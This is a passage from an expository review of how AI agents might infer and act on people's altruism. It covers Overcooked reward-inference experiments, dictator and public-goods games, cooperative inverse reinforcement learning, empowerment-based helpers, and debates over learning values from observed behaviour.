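The more practical test was a simulated kitchen based on *Overcooked*. Three computer-controlled chefs took turns working in pairs. Chef 1 earned a point for delivering soup, chef 3 for cooking it, and chef 2 for either. Villin and Dimitrakakis made the chefs selfish or mildly antisocial by drawing each λ at random between −0.25 and 0. Each learning method received 1,000 recordings of 1,000 steps each, either all from one pair or divided among the three pairs.

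They then replaced one chef with an AI partner. The AI acted on the inferred rewards, but the researchers set its λ, from −8 to 8. To see whether the AI's altruism helped, they compared how much the remaining chef earned beside it with how much the same chef earned beside an AI that knew the true rewards.

| Method | Error in λ | Error in the chefs' own rewards | Error in what the partner earns |
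|---|---|---|---|
| Villin and Dimitrakakis's method, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| The same method, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| Multi-Agent Marginal Q-Learning, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Behavioural cloning | – | – | 0.548 |

With recordings from all three pairs, the researchers could make the AI as helpful or as hostile as they chose, although every demonstrator had been selfish or worse. Multi-Agent Marginal Q-Learning, an existing method for inferring rewards in groups, failed in a more worrying way. Raising its λ, which makes an AI try harder to give its partner what it has inferred the partner wants, left the partner no better off and in some cases worse off. If the inference is wrong, a higher λ makes the AI try harder to give its partner the wrong thing.

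Most of the improvement seems to come from the extra pairs rather than the new method. With one pair, the new method's error in what the partner earned was 0.330, not far below the other method's 0.450. With three pairs, the new method's error fell to 0.025. The other method was given only one pair, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would have done with three.

The error of 0.008 in λ is also less impressive than it looks. If random guessing means picking any number in the range the program considered, from −5 to 5, a scaled error of 0.008 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.26, and 0.076 to a miss of about 0.8. The true values all lay within 0.25 of one another. On that reading, the method could tell that the chefs were neither extremely altruistic nor extremely spiteful, but it could not reliably tell a mildly spiteful chef from a selfish one. The two values that Oliveira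 and colleagues used in their donation game, 0.08 and 0.27, differ by only 0.19.

The AI partner succeeded anyway, because the researchers set its λ and it needed the recordings only to learn what the chefs wanted. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a machine can learn who to help, and with what, than that it can measure how much the demonstrators cared about others.

### How people differ from the simulated chefs

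The simulated chefs followed the softmax rule, and the method evaluates every proposed reward by comparing behaviour with that same rule. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that it is unclear whether their measures of the difference capture human irrationality. A cook who overlooks requests when busy, or gives up on the bridge after one failed attempt, makes systematic errors that the program could wrongly interpret as preferences.

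The estimates also depended on assumptions not contained in the recordings. In further tests, Villin and Dimitrakakis varied the prior, the range of rewards treated as plausible before the program receives any data. When the prior was too narrow or too wide, the program had difficulty recovering λ, and with almost no prior at all, its estimates of what agents wanted were no better than guesses. It also had difficulty when behaviour was very random or almost perfectly consistent. Estimates of λ were more sensitive to such settings than estimates of the agents' own rewards. These results roughly fit Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, although the assumptions needed here were modest.

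The method also used more data, a million steps from three chefs, whereas the cooking game yielded about ten onion choices per participant. Each participant also met only one partner, a bot that behaved the same way in every Round 1. To use the theorem, Oliveira and colleagues would have needed to pair each person with partners with different goals, such as one who earned points for soup and another who earned them for something that needed no onions.

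The model also assumes that agents know what their partners want. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this reasonable for people who are familiar with one another, but strangers often guess wrong. A generous chef who keeps handing tomatoes to a partner who only wants to deliver soup could block the counter and be assigned a negative λ. Points in the cooking game had no cash value, so an observer couldn't be sure how much participants cared about their own points, let alone what they assumed about the other player.

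The assumption people most clearly break is that λ is the same towards everyone. In the cooking game, participants whose partner had given them onions then shared about twice as much as before. Suppose chefs B and C want plates equally, but A values giving one to B at 0.5 points and to C at 0.3, because B has helped A before. No single λ fits both numbers, so the program has to attribute the difference to something else, perhaps to B wanting plates more than C does or to A choosing erratically.

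A designer could give A a separate λ for each partner. Three chefs would then have six weights instead of three, and in a two-player game each weight would affect only one pair. The observer could no longer see the same weight applied to different partners, which the theorem relied on. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest that future models let λ depend on what has happened so far, and they mention related work in which agents are kinder to those with a good reputation. Such models would describe people better, but inferring λ would require more data or stronger assumptions.

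Even an accurate λ can mislead if the recording ends too soon, because help that A gives in expectation of a later favour then looks as if A puts weight on B's reward. A longer recording would show the favour, but it would not reveal a reward that never appears in the kitchen, such as A's pleasure at being thought generous, unless the designer had included it among the things A might want.

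## What a person's generosity reveals about motive

Someone who shares an onion or gives away a dollar may care about the person who gets it, but other explanations usually fit the act just as well. Observers can tell these explanations apart when the situation changes, because people with different motives stop giving at different points.

| Explanation | What the giver wants | When the giving should stop |
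|---|---|---|
| Concern | The recipient to be better off | When the gift wouldn't help |
| Warm glow | The satisfaction of having given | When giving no longer feels good |
| Social pressure | Not to look selfish | When nobody will know there was a choice |
| Norm-following | To do what the situation calls for | When a different rule seems to apply |
| Expected return | A favour later on | When the two won't meet again |
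| Confusion | More for themselves | When they understand the rules |

The economist James Andreoni developed the idea of "warm glow", the good feeling people get from giving, in a 1990 paper. Suppose a shelter is $20 short of what it needs, and a stranger pays the $20 just before a regular donor was going to. A donor who only wanted the shelter to have the money can now keep theirs, but one who gives for the glow still has a reason to give. Whether a gift is selfish depends on whether the donor gave in order to get the feeling, not on whether they felt pleased afterwards.

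Economists often test these explanations with the dictator game, in which one player, the "dictator", divides some money with an anonymous partner who must accept the result. The partner can't retaliate or return the favour, which should rule out expected return as a motive. *What you don't know won't hurt me* (Dana, Cain and Dawes, 2006) reports that dictators across several studies gave away 20–30% of the money on average. One possible explanation is that they cared about their partners.

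### Letting people take as well as give

*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) tested that conclusion by adding options. Students at the University of Maryland each received $5, and the dictators received another $5 that they could share. In some versions, dictators could also take money from their partner. In the last version, both players first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

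| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer to partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Concern for the partner doesn't easily explain why the share of people who gave fell from 71% to 35% when they could also take a dollar. Someone who gives $1 when they could give nothing seems to prefer that the partner have it. The option to take might tempt people who would otherwise have given nothing, but a gift is still just as useful to the partner, so the givers should keep giving. List suggests that the option changed the social norm. Giving nothing is the most selfish choice in the ordinary game, but it looks moderate when taking is possible.

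Bardsley (2008) also found in *Dictator game giving* that people became less generous when they could take money as well as give it. He considers whether people judge an option by comparing it with the others on offer, or give because the experiment seems to call for it, and thinks the evidence favours the second explanation. An agent trained only on the ordinary game would have no data from which to learn either pattern, and might keep giving in a game where most people take.

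When both players had earned their money, only 13 of 47 dictators took anything, although each could have taken $5 from a stranger without being punished. The other 34 may have cared about the stranger or just respected what the stranger had earned, so the results don't show that people have no regard for others. A later experiment kept the possible final payoffs the same but varied how much dictators had to take to reach them. Partners tended to end up with more when dictators had to take more, which suggests that people dislike taking a dollar more than they like giving one.

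### Paying to leave quietly

Dana and colleagues asked 40 students to divide $10 with a partner. After the students had written down their decisions, but before the partners had heard about the game, the researchers offered each student $9 to leave. If the student accepted, the partner would get nothing and never learn there had been money to share.

Leaving with $9 makes little sense for someone who cares only about money, because they could stay and keep the whole $10, or for someone who cares about the partner, because they could stay, keep $9 and give away $1. Yet 11 of the 40 left, as did 9 of 21 in a repeat of the experiment. Across both groups, 43 people had planned to give something, and 17 of them took the $9 instead.

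In another version, the partner received any gift as an unexplained extra payment for an earlier task. Only 1 of 24 dictators paid to leave this private game. If people had been leaving to avoid a hard decision, or because they took the researchers' offer as a hint, they should have left the private game as often as the ordinary one. The people who left the ordinary game seem to have done so to avoid the partner's disappointment.

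Dana and colleagues describe this motive with a formula much like the one Ben-Ner and colleagues used for children who had watched an adult give:

$$U = X - m - \alpha\,|\mu - m|$$

Here *X* is the money to divide, *m* is the gift, μ is what the dictator thinks the partner expects, and α is how much it bothers the dictator to depart from that. Suppose the partner expects $5 out of $10. A dictator with α = 2 gets 5 from giving $5 and 0 from giving nothing, so they give $5. But they get 9 from leaving, because a partner who doesn't know about the money expects none. In a recording of the ordinary game, this dictator would look very generous, although the formula doesn't include the partner's welfare. Dana and colleagues compare leaving to crossing the street to avoid a beggar.

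Social pressure doesn't explain all the giving, though. In the private game, 13 of 24 dictators still planned to give something. The average gift across all 24 was $1.79, compared with $2.67 in the repeat of the ordinary game, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, also tested a version in which the recipients didn't know they were part of an experiment, and concluded that the people who gave had their own reasons.

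### Choosing not to know

In 2007, Dana and two other researchers published an experiment in which people could avoid finding out how their choice affected someone else. Option A paid the chooser $6 and option B paid $5. Choosers didn't know which option was better for the other player, but they could find out for free by clicking a button.

In experiments of this kind, about half of people don't click. They choose the selfish option much more often than people who know from the start that giving up a dollar would help. Someone who wanted the $6 without feeling unfair would have a reason not to click, unlike someone who wanted the other player to do well. Some people may not have bothered to click, but that would also suggest they didn't care much.

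In this case, people may be trying to look good to themselves. A 2009 replication found the same pattern even though the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. In later experiments, some people paid to stay ignorant, and many were willing to see the information only after they had decided.

### Contributing when nobody benefits

Confusion is easiest to study in public goods games. Suppose four players contribute to a common pot, the experimenter adds 60%, and the total is split equally. Each unit contributed then returns 0.4 units to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 between them. Many players are "conditional cooperators", who contribute more when others do, and researchers often attribute this to a sense of fairness.

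Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, had people play with computers, so that their contributions couldn't help anyone. The players still divided into the same types as in games with other people. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half were conditional cooperators, who were more likely to misunderstand the game than the players who contributed nothing. On this account, people who seem to be cooperating may be trying to make money and failing because they misunderstand the game.

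Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. Participants had to pass a quiz on the rules before they could start, and afterwards no more than 4% failed a question about how to earn the most. The researchers concluded that social preferences are crucial when people play with other people, and that contributions to computers may mostly come from social norms.

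Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) reply in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of the players in one of Wang's experiments got a different question wrong. That question, which Burton-Chellew and colleagues had asked, was whether a player's most profitable contribution in a round depends on what the others contribute. It doesn't, because a player loses 0.6 on each unit they contribute, whatever the others do. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) add in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that Wang's team had no comparison group that received the usual, shorter instructions.

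Other experiments give mixed evidence about whether players contribute out of altruism. In one, described in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, telling some players which strategies would earn the most for themselves and for the group had no significant effect on contributions. But in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West used data from 237 published games to study why contributions fall over time. They found that the rate of decline fitted players learning from their own earnings better than it fitted altruists losing patience with selfish partners.

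In another experiment, which varied the financial incentives, conditional cooperators matched others' contributions only when doing so made the group better off overall. A confused player would be unlikely to make that distinction, and one who just enjoyed contributing would have no reason to. The researchers attributed the pattern to a social norm.

Confusion probably explains some contributions but not all of them. But if Wang and colleagues are right that people contribute to a pot shared with machines because of a norm, the same norm could explain why they contribute to one shared with people, so contributing isn't enough to show concern for the other players. Some of the players whom Hausladen and colleagues' model labelled cooperative may also have been following a norm or misunderstanding the game.

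### Batson's case for real concern

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson spent decades testing whether people ever help because they ultimately want someone else to be better off. In a 1981 experiment, Batson and colleagues had 44 women watch a student called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, then offered them the chance to take her place. Elaine was an actress on videotape. To vary how much empathy the women felt, the researchers told half of them that Elaine's interests and values were much like their own. They also told half the women they could leave after two of the ten rounds, and the others that they had to watch all ten.

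| Offered to take Elaine's place | Could leave early | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different from them | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar to them | 91% | 82% |

If people help only to end their own distress at seeing someone suffer, we would expect them to leave when they can. Most of the women who thought Elaine was different from them left, but nearly all of those who thought she was similar offered to take the shocks for her. Batson took this as evidence that empathy produces a real desire for the other person's good.

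The main objection is that leaving the room may not end the distress. A woman who felt for Elaine could expect to keep thinking about her or to feel guilty, and taking Elaine's place would prevent both. Later researchers told participants that they would soon forget what they had seen, but those who felt empathy still tended to help. In 1997, Robert Cialdini and colleagues had raised a different objection, proposing that empathy makes people see the other person as partly themselves, so in helping that person they are partly helping themselves.

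No experiment can remove every selfish motive at once, so a critic can always suggest another or a combination of several. But this reply becomes less convincing as the critic needs more motives to explain the results. Batson's experiments are good evidence that some people sometimes help out of concern for others, at least when they feel empathy. They don't show how common this is among people who share an onion with a stranger during a 60-second game.

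### What an agent would do in private or without a request

What an agent learns from people depends on which features of the situation its designers record, and it doesn't automatically take on those people's motives. Two invented groups of cooks illustrate this.

Suppose a cook loses one point by sharing an onion, and cooks share 40% of the time when someone is watching. With a choice precision of β = 3, the cooks value sharing at ln(0.4/0.6)/3, or about −0.14 points, relative to keeping the onion. Since they lose a point by sharing, something about sharing must be worth about 0.86 points to them.

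Cooks who care about the other player place the 0.86 value on that player having an onion, so they share just as often in private. Cooks moved by social pressure place it on not looking selfish, which doesn't matter when nobody is watching. Sharing is then worth one point less to them than keeping the onion, so they share only about 5% of the time.

If the agent's inputs don't include whether anyone is watching, it will credit the 0.86 points to sharing the onion. It will then share 40% of the time in private, eight times as often as the pressured cooks it learned from. That could be welcome in a kitchen, but an agent that managed someone's money this way might give away money the owner would have kept.

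Now suppose the cooks follow a rule to help people who ask. They share 40% of the time when asked and 5% of the time otherwise. If every recording includes a request but the agent's inputs leave it out, as they left out the bot's calls for help in the cooking game, the agent will share 40% of the time whether or not anyone asks.

Recording the requests would solve that problem but could create another. If the recordings include rounds with and without a request, the agent can assign the 0.86 points to answering a request. It will then share 5% of the time with a player who badly needs an onion but can't ask, and 40% of the time with a player who has plenty and asks anyway. A cook who cared about the other player would probably share more often with the one who needs the onion.

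How people act before they are asked for help can also reveal their motives. Dana and colleagues describe a 1973 study by Samuel Gaertner in which a Black caller claimed to have dialled a wrong number with his last dime and asked white people to phone a tow truck for him. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could ask. An agent that learned only from the completed requests would miss the early hang-ups.

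### Choices that separate motives

The theorem about changing a person's partners showed that the right changes can reveal how much someone values others' rewards. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis varied the payoffs instead of the partners and tested the approach on real people.

In a standard dictator game, the total is fixed, so when a dictator who starts with more gives away a dollar, the gift both helps the partner and narrows the gap between them. Either concern for the partner or dislike of inequality could therefore explain the gift. Other choices can distinguish the two motives. In the invented examples below, each pair lists the chooser's payoff first and the other player's second. Each chooser's social motive is strong enough to outweigh one point of their own payoff.

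| Choice | Wants the other to have more | Dislikes inequality | Wants to be ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) or (3, 2) | (3, 2) | (3, 2) | (4, 1) |
| (3, 3) or (3, 5) | (3, 5) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| (5, 3) or (4, 3) | (5, 3) | (4, 3) | (5, 3) |

No single row separates all three motives, but each column has a different pattern. Stanley and colleagues drew payoffs at random from 1 to 5, which gives 625 possible choices. Leaving out some exponents that let large payoffs count for more or less than in proportion, their preferred formula for how much a person values an outcome is roughly

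$$U = V_s\,\pi_s + V_o\,\pi_o - a\max(\pi_o - \pi_s, 0) - g\max(\pi_s - \pi_o, 0)$$

The chooser receives π*ₛ* and the other player receives π*ₒ*. *Vₛ* and *Vₒ* are the weights on those payoffs, *a* is dislike of receiving less than the other player, and *g* is dislike of receiving more. After each choice, the Bayesian model raises the probability of weights that made the choice likely under the softmax rule and lowers the probability of the others.

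Stanley and colleagues first tested their fitting method on 73 simulated people whose true weights they knew, each making 60 choices. The estimated and true weights correlated at 0.86 for the other player's payoff, 0.83 for one's own payoff, 0.71 for dislike of being behind and 0.60 for dislike of being ahead. Sixty varied choices were therefore enough to rank the simulated people fairly well by altruism, but the cooking game recorded only about ten choices per person.

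The researchers then had 73 students play in groups of four to eight, taking turns to choose and to predict others' choices. A third of the students put a negative weight on the other player's payoff. The researchers report that students who put no negative weight on either payoff valued their own, on average, about nine times as much as the other player's. But this figure is an average of ratios, so a few students who gave almost no weight to the other player could have raised it a lot. The same students put an average of about 75% of their combined weight on their own payoff, or about three to one.

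Dislike of being ahead had an average weight of 0.26, compared with 0.05 for unconditional altruism. Many of the students seem to have helped mainly when the other player was worse off. In the cooking game, the other player always had the harder kitchen, so the recordings couldn't have separated this motive from a general wish to help.

People can also infer motives from varied choices. In another experiment, 83 participants watched four computer-controlled players with different fixed preferences and predicted what each would do next. A model that placed those preferences on a continuous scale matched the participants' predictions better than any of more than 15,000 models that sorted players into a few types.

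An important limitation of the recovery test is that the simulated people chose exactly as the formula assumes, and real people may not. A different formula fitted 37 of the 73 students better. The students also played for course credit and knew how likely they were to meet the same person again, so some may have been generous hoping the other person would return the favour. The model deliberately leaves out reputation and norms. If someone raised another person's payoff for the good feeling it gave them (a "warm glow"), the model would count that as weight on the other person's payoff.

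Researchers could separate those motives by combining varied payoffs with the changes used in the other experiments. Suppose two cooks each share an onion in 40% of ordinary rounds. The first still shares 35% of the time when the other player won't know who left it, but only 5% when the other player can't use it. The second shares only 5% of the time when the other player won't know who left it, but still shares 40% of the time when the other player is watching and can't use the onion. Most of the first cook's sharing depends on whether it helps, and most of the second's depends on being seen.

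A third kind of round could test whether the first cook shares out of concern for the other player or for the warm glow of giving. In these rounds, a machine delivers an onion to the other player whenever the cook doesn't. A cook who only wants the other player to have an onion can stop sharing, while one who wants to be the giver still has a reason to share.

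## Adopting a person's values or helping that person

Even if a machine could infer exactly what a cook wants, its designer would still have to decide how it should use that knowledge. Oliveira and colleagues had their agents adopt the inferred reward function as their own. "Onions in pot" then refers to the agent's own pot, so the agent is rewarded for making soup for itself, not for the cook.

Suppose such an agent works in the kitchen next to the cook it learned from and has one onion. It values putting the onion in its own pot at 1. The cook is now the "other player", so the agent values giving the cook the onion at 0.27 if it learned from Latino participants and 0.08 if it learned from White participants. Unless cooking takes much longer than sharing, the agent keeps the onion in both cases.

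In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) see an obvious flaw in having a robot learn a person's reward function and adopt it as its own. A robot that watches people in the morning can work out that they want coffee, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee". They would give the robot one fixed objective, to get the person what the person wants.

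Adopting a person's reward function makes sense when the machine takes that person's place. A navigation program that has learned what taxi drivers avoid can choose a route as a driver would, which helps the driver. The agents in the donation game were not acting for anyone, yet the researchers gave them a reward of 1 for having money of their own, so the agents had to weigh another's poverty against an interest that no person needed them to have.

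### A game in which only the person knows the goal

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a game with two players, a person and a robot. Both see the state of the world, choose actions and see what the other did. They also receive the same reward,

$$R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$$

where *s* is the state, *a*_H and *a*_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for the person's preferences. The person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each value that θ might have, and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act.

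In the kitchen, let θ be how much the cook values an onion for the other player, compared with one in the cook's own pot. Both the cook and the robot now score 1 for an onion in the cook's pot, and θ for one that reaches the other player. An onion in the robot's pot scores nothing. If the robot estimates θ at 0.27, it gives its onion to the cook, unless the same effort would get at least four onions to the other player (4 × 0.27 = 1.08). The cook's generosity still affects what the robot does, because the robot helps carry out the cook's wishes for the other player.

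This robot has no separate reward to lose, so its help doesn't meet the behavioural definition of altruism, which requires the helper to give something up. It is closer to the motivational definition, because it pursues the person's reward as an end in itself, although what people want is not always good for them.

### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that demonstrators do the task as well as they can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to prove that this is not always the best way to teach.

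Suppose a person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the person and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignores the robot makes two staples. The robot can tell that the person prefers staples, but not that the preference is slight. It makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. If the person had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, which are worth 50. The person would have gained 4.1 afterwards by giving up 0.02 in the demonstration.

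More generally, let a paperclip be worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Demonstrating one of each brings 1 + 50 = 51 in total, while demonstrating two staples brings (2 + 90)(1 − θ). The mixed demonstration is better than two staples when

$$51 > 92(1 - \theta), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \theta > 41/92 \approx 0.446$$

By symmetry, making one of each is better than making two paperclips when θ is below about 0.554. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

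The researchers then simulated a person steering a robot around a grid, using 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The robot learned by Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy method. In one example, the simulated expert went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A simulated teacher instead visited both rewarding areas. Robots that watched the teacher inferred the preferences more accurately, and acted on them better, than robots that watched the expert.

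This suggests asking some participants in the cooking game to teach. A cook who shares only with a player who is behind could then demonstrate one round with a losing partner and one with a winning partner, instead of showing only what happened to come up in a single minute of play.

Even in the cooperative game, the robot still has to infer θ from behaviour, so it needs assumptions about how people make mistakes. The best strategies also require the person and the robot to coordinate beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. And the robot does not judge what it learns, so if θ is negative because the cook wants the other player to fail, the robot will help the cook make that happen.

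### Helping by widening someone's choices

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained agents to help a "leader" by giving it more options, without inferring its goals. They reasoned that being able to reach many situations helps with most goals, so an agent can expect to be useful even if it knows nothing about the leader's goal.

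The helper looks for the policy that maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, C_L(s^t)$$

where *C*_L(*s*ᵗ) is the amount of choice the leader has in the state at time *t*, and γ is the discount factor. The researchers measured choice in three ways:

- Discrete choice counts the states the leader could reach within a set number of steps.
- Entropic choice measures how varied the leader's likely future states are, so states it would hardly ever reach count for little.
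- Immediate choice measures how varied the leader's next action is.

Immediate choice is the easiest measure to compute, but it depends on what the leader tends to do as well as what it could do. A leader with four equally likely moves scores 2 bits, while one that knows exactly where it wants to go and has a clear path there scores close to zero.

In the first test, the leader wanted an apple behind a door that only the helper could open, by standing on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future learned to stand there. In the next test, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor and the leader needed no help. Far-sighted helpers kept out of the way. But some helpers that looked only a few steps ahead blocked the leader from reaching the apple, because they were protecting the leader's options and a leader in a dead end has few places to go.

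The researchers also tried two harder games. In one, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and the helper did about as well as one that received the leader's own reward. In the other, a game of tag, three helpers shielded the leader from its pursuers, who caught it less often than when the helpers received the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the helpers did better because they got feedback on the leader's choices at every step, whereas the leader's reward changed mainly when the pursuers caught the leader.

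In both harder games, the researchers computed the leader's choice directly from its policy, which an observer of real people would have to estimate. The leaders were programs with fixed policies. The researchers acknowledge that having more choice does not guarantee that the leader gets more of what it wants.

Later work measures a person's influence over the future, known as empowerment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes a helper that tries to make the person's current action affect what happens later as much as possible. If a door is locked, pushing it and walking away lead to much the same future, so the helper can give the person more influence by unlocking it.

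The researchers tested this helper in *Overcooked* with a simulated person trained by behavioural cloning. They compared the helper with one that inferred the person's reward, one that used an older empowerment method and one that acted at random. Higher scores are better.

| Kitchen | New empowerment method | Inferred reward | Older empowerment method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
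| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the cramped room, the helper that inferred a reward did worse than one that moved at random, so acting on a poor guess about what someone wants can be worse than not guessing. The older empowerment method did even worse, so a helper that tries to widen someone's choices can also fail if it measures those choices badly.

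Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with real users in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer had a decision to make. In training, they chose the longest stretch of human-written code to which a language model assigned a high enough probability, and taught the assistant to suggest only that much. Eighteen people tried it, and 78% preferred it to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often, although it made 38% fewer. This is encouraging, but the study was small, and programming has many routine passages that almost anyone would be glad to skip.

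### When more choice is the wrong kind of help

People often pursue goals that reduce their options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of where to go on holiday. A helper that aimed only to maximise the family's options would try to stop them from having the child. The blocked corridor was a small version of the same failure, but looking further ahead wouldn't necessarily help here, because the family's options may stay narrower for years.

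Helping one person can also take choices away from somebody else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed an assistant, its user and a bystander in simulated grids with movable boxes. They trained the assistant to help the user, then checked whether the bystander had less influence than with a reference assistant, such as one acting at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost influence in 27–96% of the grids. This was a side effect of helping the user, as the assistant moved boxes out of the user's way and some ended up in the bystander's. The researchers compare it to scheduling software that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for one manager.

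How often this happened on the same grids depended strongly on the assistant's objective. A designer could add the bystander's empowerment to the objective, multiplied by a weight λ. Yang and colleagues mention this possibility but did not use it for their user-directed assistant. Here λ is again an altruism weight, which the designer would have to choose or learn from somebody, so the question remains whether people's behaviour is a good source for it.

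### Common conduct and good conduct

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) distinguishes what people value, which researchers can observe, from what is valuable, which they cannot establish by observation alone. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, concludes that "AI cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices". People could be mistaken, and someone still has to decide whose conduct the AI should learn from and whether to exclude people who behave badly.

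Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, treat the problem as one of logic. "Few people tell the truth" does not imply that lying is ethical. Likewise, the rate at which a group of cooks shares onions does not establish how much they should share.

Kim and colleagues accept that adding the premise "machines ought to have our values" would fill the gap and make the argument valid, but they consider the premise self-defeating. Most people cheat a little, and people don't want to have all the values they observe in others. The premise would be more plausible if it referred to the values we endorse, but then a recording of what people do would be the wrong evidence, or at least not enough. Oliveira and colleagues recorded how much participants shared but did not examine their beliefs. A participant who shared nothing while learning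 the controls may have thought that a decent player would share.

Gabriel lists three problems with treating choices as a guide to what a machine should do:

- People choose things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction, for example.
- They have preferences about how others should live, and some want others to suffer.
- They adapt to what they can get, so someone who has had little may ask for little.

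In a cooking game, a player who has always made the long walk for onions may stop asking for help. An AI agent that learned from the player's requests would then infer that the player needed no help. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that preferences inferred from behaviour are not enough for aligning AI, and notes that a person can click on a link without benefiting from it.

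These objections also apply to cooperative IRL. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical. A robot that serves a person's preferences does not want the coffee for itself, but it may still serve a preference that nobody should act on.

### The case for learning from a community

Oliveira and colleagues note that cultures differ in their values, norms and practices, which makes a universal moral code hard to construct. They object to a "one-size-fits-all" AI trained on data from across the internet, because what is acceptable in one culture may not be in another, and people find it hard to appreciate values unlike their own. An AI that keeps learning from the community around it could adapt as that community changes, without a developer having to write new rules.

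Gabriel's argument partly supports this proposal. Shared ideals help communities cooperate and remain stable, so aligning a machine with a community's moral beliefs may be prudent even if nobody can prove those beliefs correct. He also thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different reasonable beliefs could accept as fair, rather than to discover the one true moral theory. A single code imposed on everyone could easily fail that test. But he defends aligning machines with beliefs about what is good, whereas Oliveira and colleagues trained their agents on behaviour.

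Learning from behaviour works best for conventions. Kim and colleagues describe a robot wheelchair that watched pedestrians and learned to keep to the right. Keeping to the same side as everyone else helps avoid collisions, so in a country where people keep left, the wheelchair should learn to keep left. But jostling doesn't become safe or considerate because other people do it, and Kim and colleagues warn that the same method would produce a "demon wheelchair" on a New York pavement where pedestrians jostle one another.

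Generosity seems to fall between the two. A community's habits affect whether people welcome a gift or find it embarrassing, and a machine could learn this by watching. But those habits don't determine how much the rich owe the poor.

A group's average is an especially weak guide to that question because it can hide a split between generous and selfish members. A machine that shares at the average rate may be following a rule that no member holds, and neither side has agreed to the compromise.

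*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows how averaging can do more serious harm. When several people judge whether a text is offensive, developers often give each judgement equal weight. If most of the judges don't notice a form of discrimination, the system learns to treat it as harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people the harm affects most, partly because they tend to know more about it.

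### Learned prejudice

Oliveira and colleagues cite evidence that children can acquire implicit racial biases by watching adults, and a machine could learn prejudice in the same way. Suppose cooks share an onion on 30 of 100 occasions with a player from their own community, but on 10 of 100 with an outsider. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, the value of sharing relative to keeping the onion is ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 points in the first case and ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20 in the second. The same calculation that would teach the machine generosity therefore teaches it that helping an insider is worth about 1.35 points more than helping an outsider.

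Leaving the other player's community out of the inputs may not help. If outsiders usually work at the far end of the kitchen, the machine can learn to share less with whoever is there. Kim and colleagues give the example of Amazon, which spent four years on a system for assessing job applicants and abandoned it in 2018. Most of the data came from men, and the system had learned to favour features associated with them.

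Deliberate misuse is also a risk. Oliveira and colleagues warn that someone could use a machine that mimics a person's cultural identity to gain that person's trust, on a scale no human impostor could manage.

### What a filter needs to know

Oliveira and colleagues propose two filters as a remedy, one to monitor what the machine observes while it learns and another to monitor what it does. Together they would block behaviour that is discriminatory, illegal or contrary to the principles of conduct in the society where the machine works.

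Both filters would be hard to apply in the invented kitchen. Cooks refuse insiders 70% of the time, so no single refusal of an outsider reveals prejudice. A filter would have to compare rates across many occasions, and then someone would have to decide how to correct the difference. The machine could share with everyone 10%, 20% or 30% of the time. Each rate removes the discrimination, but the recordings don't show which one is right.

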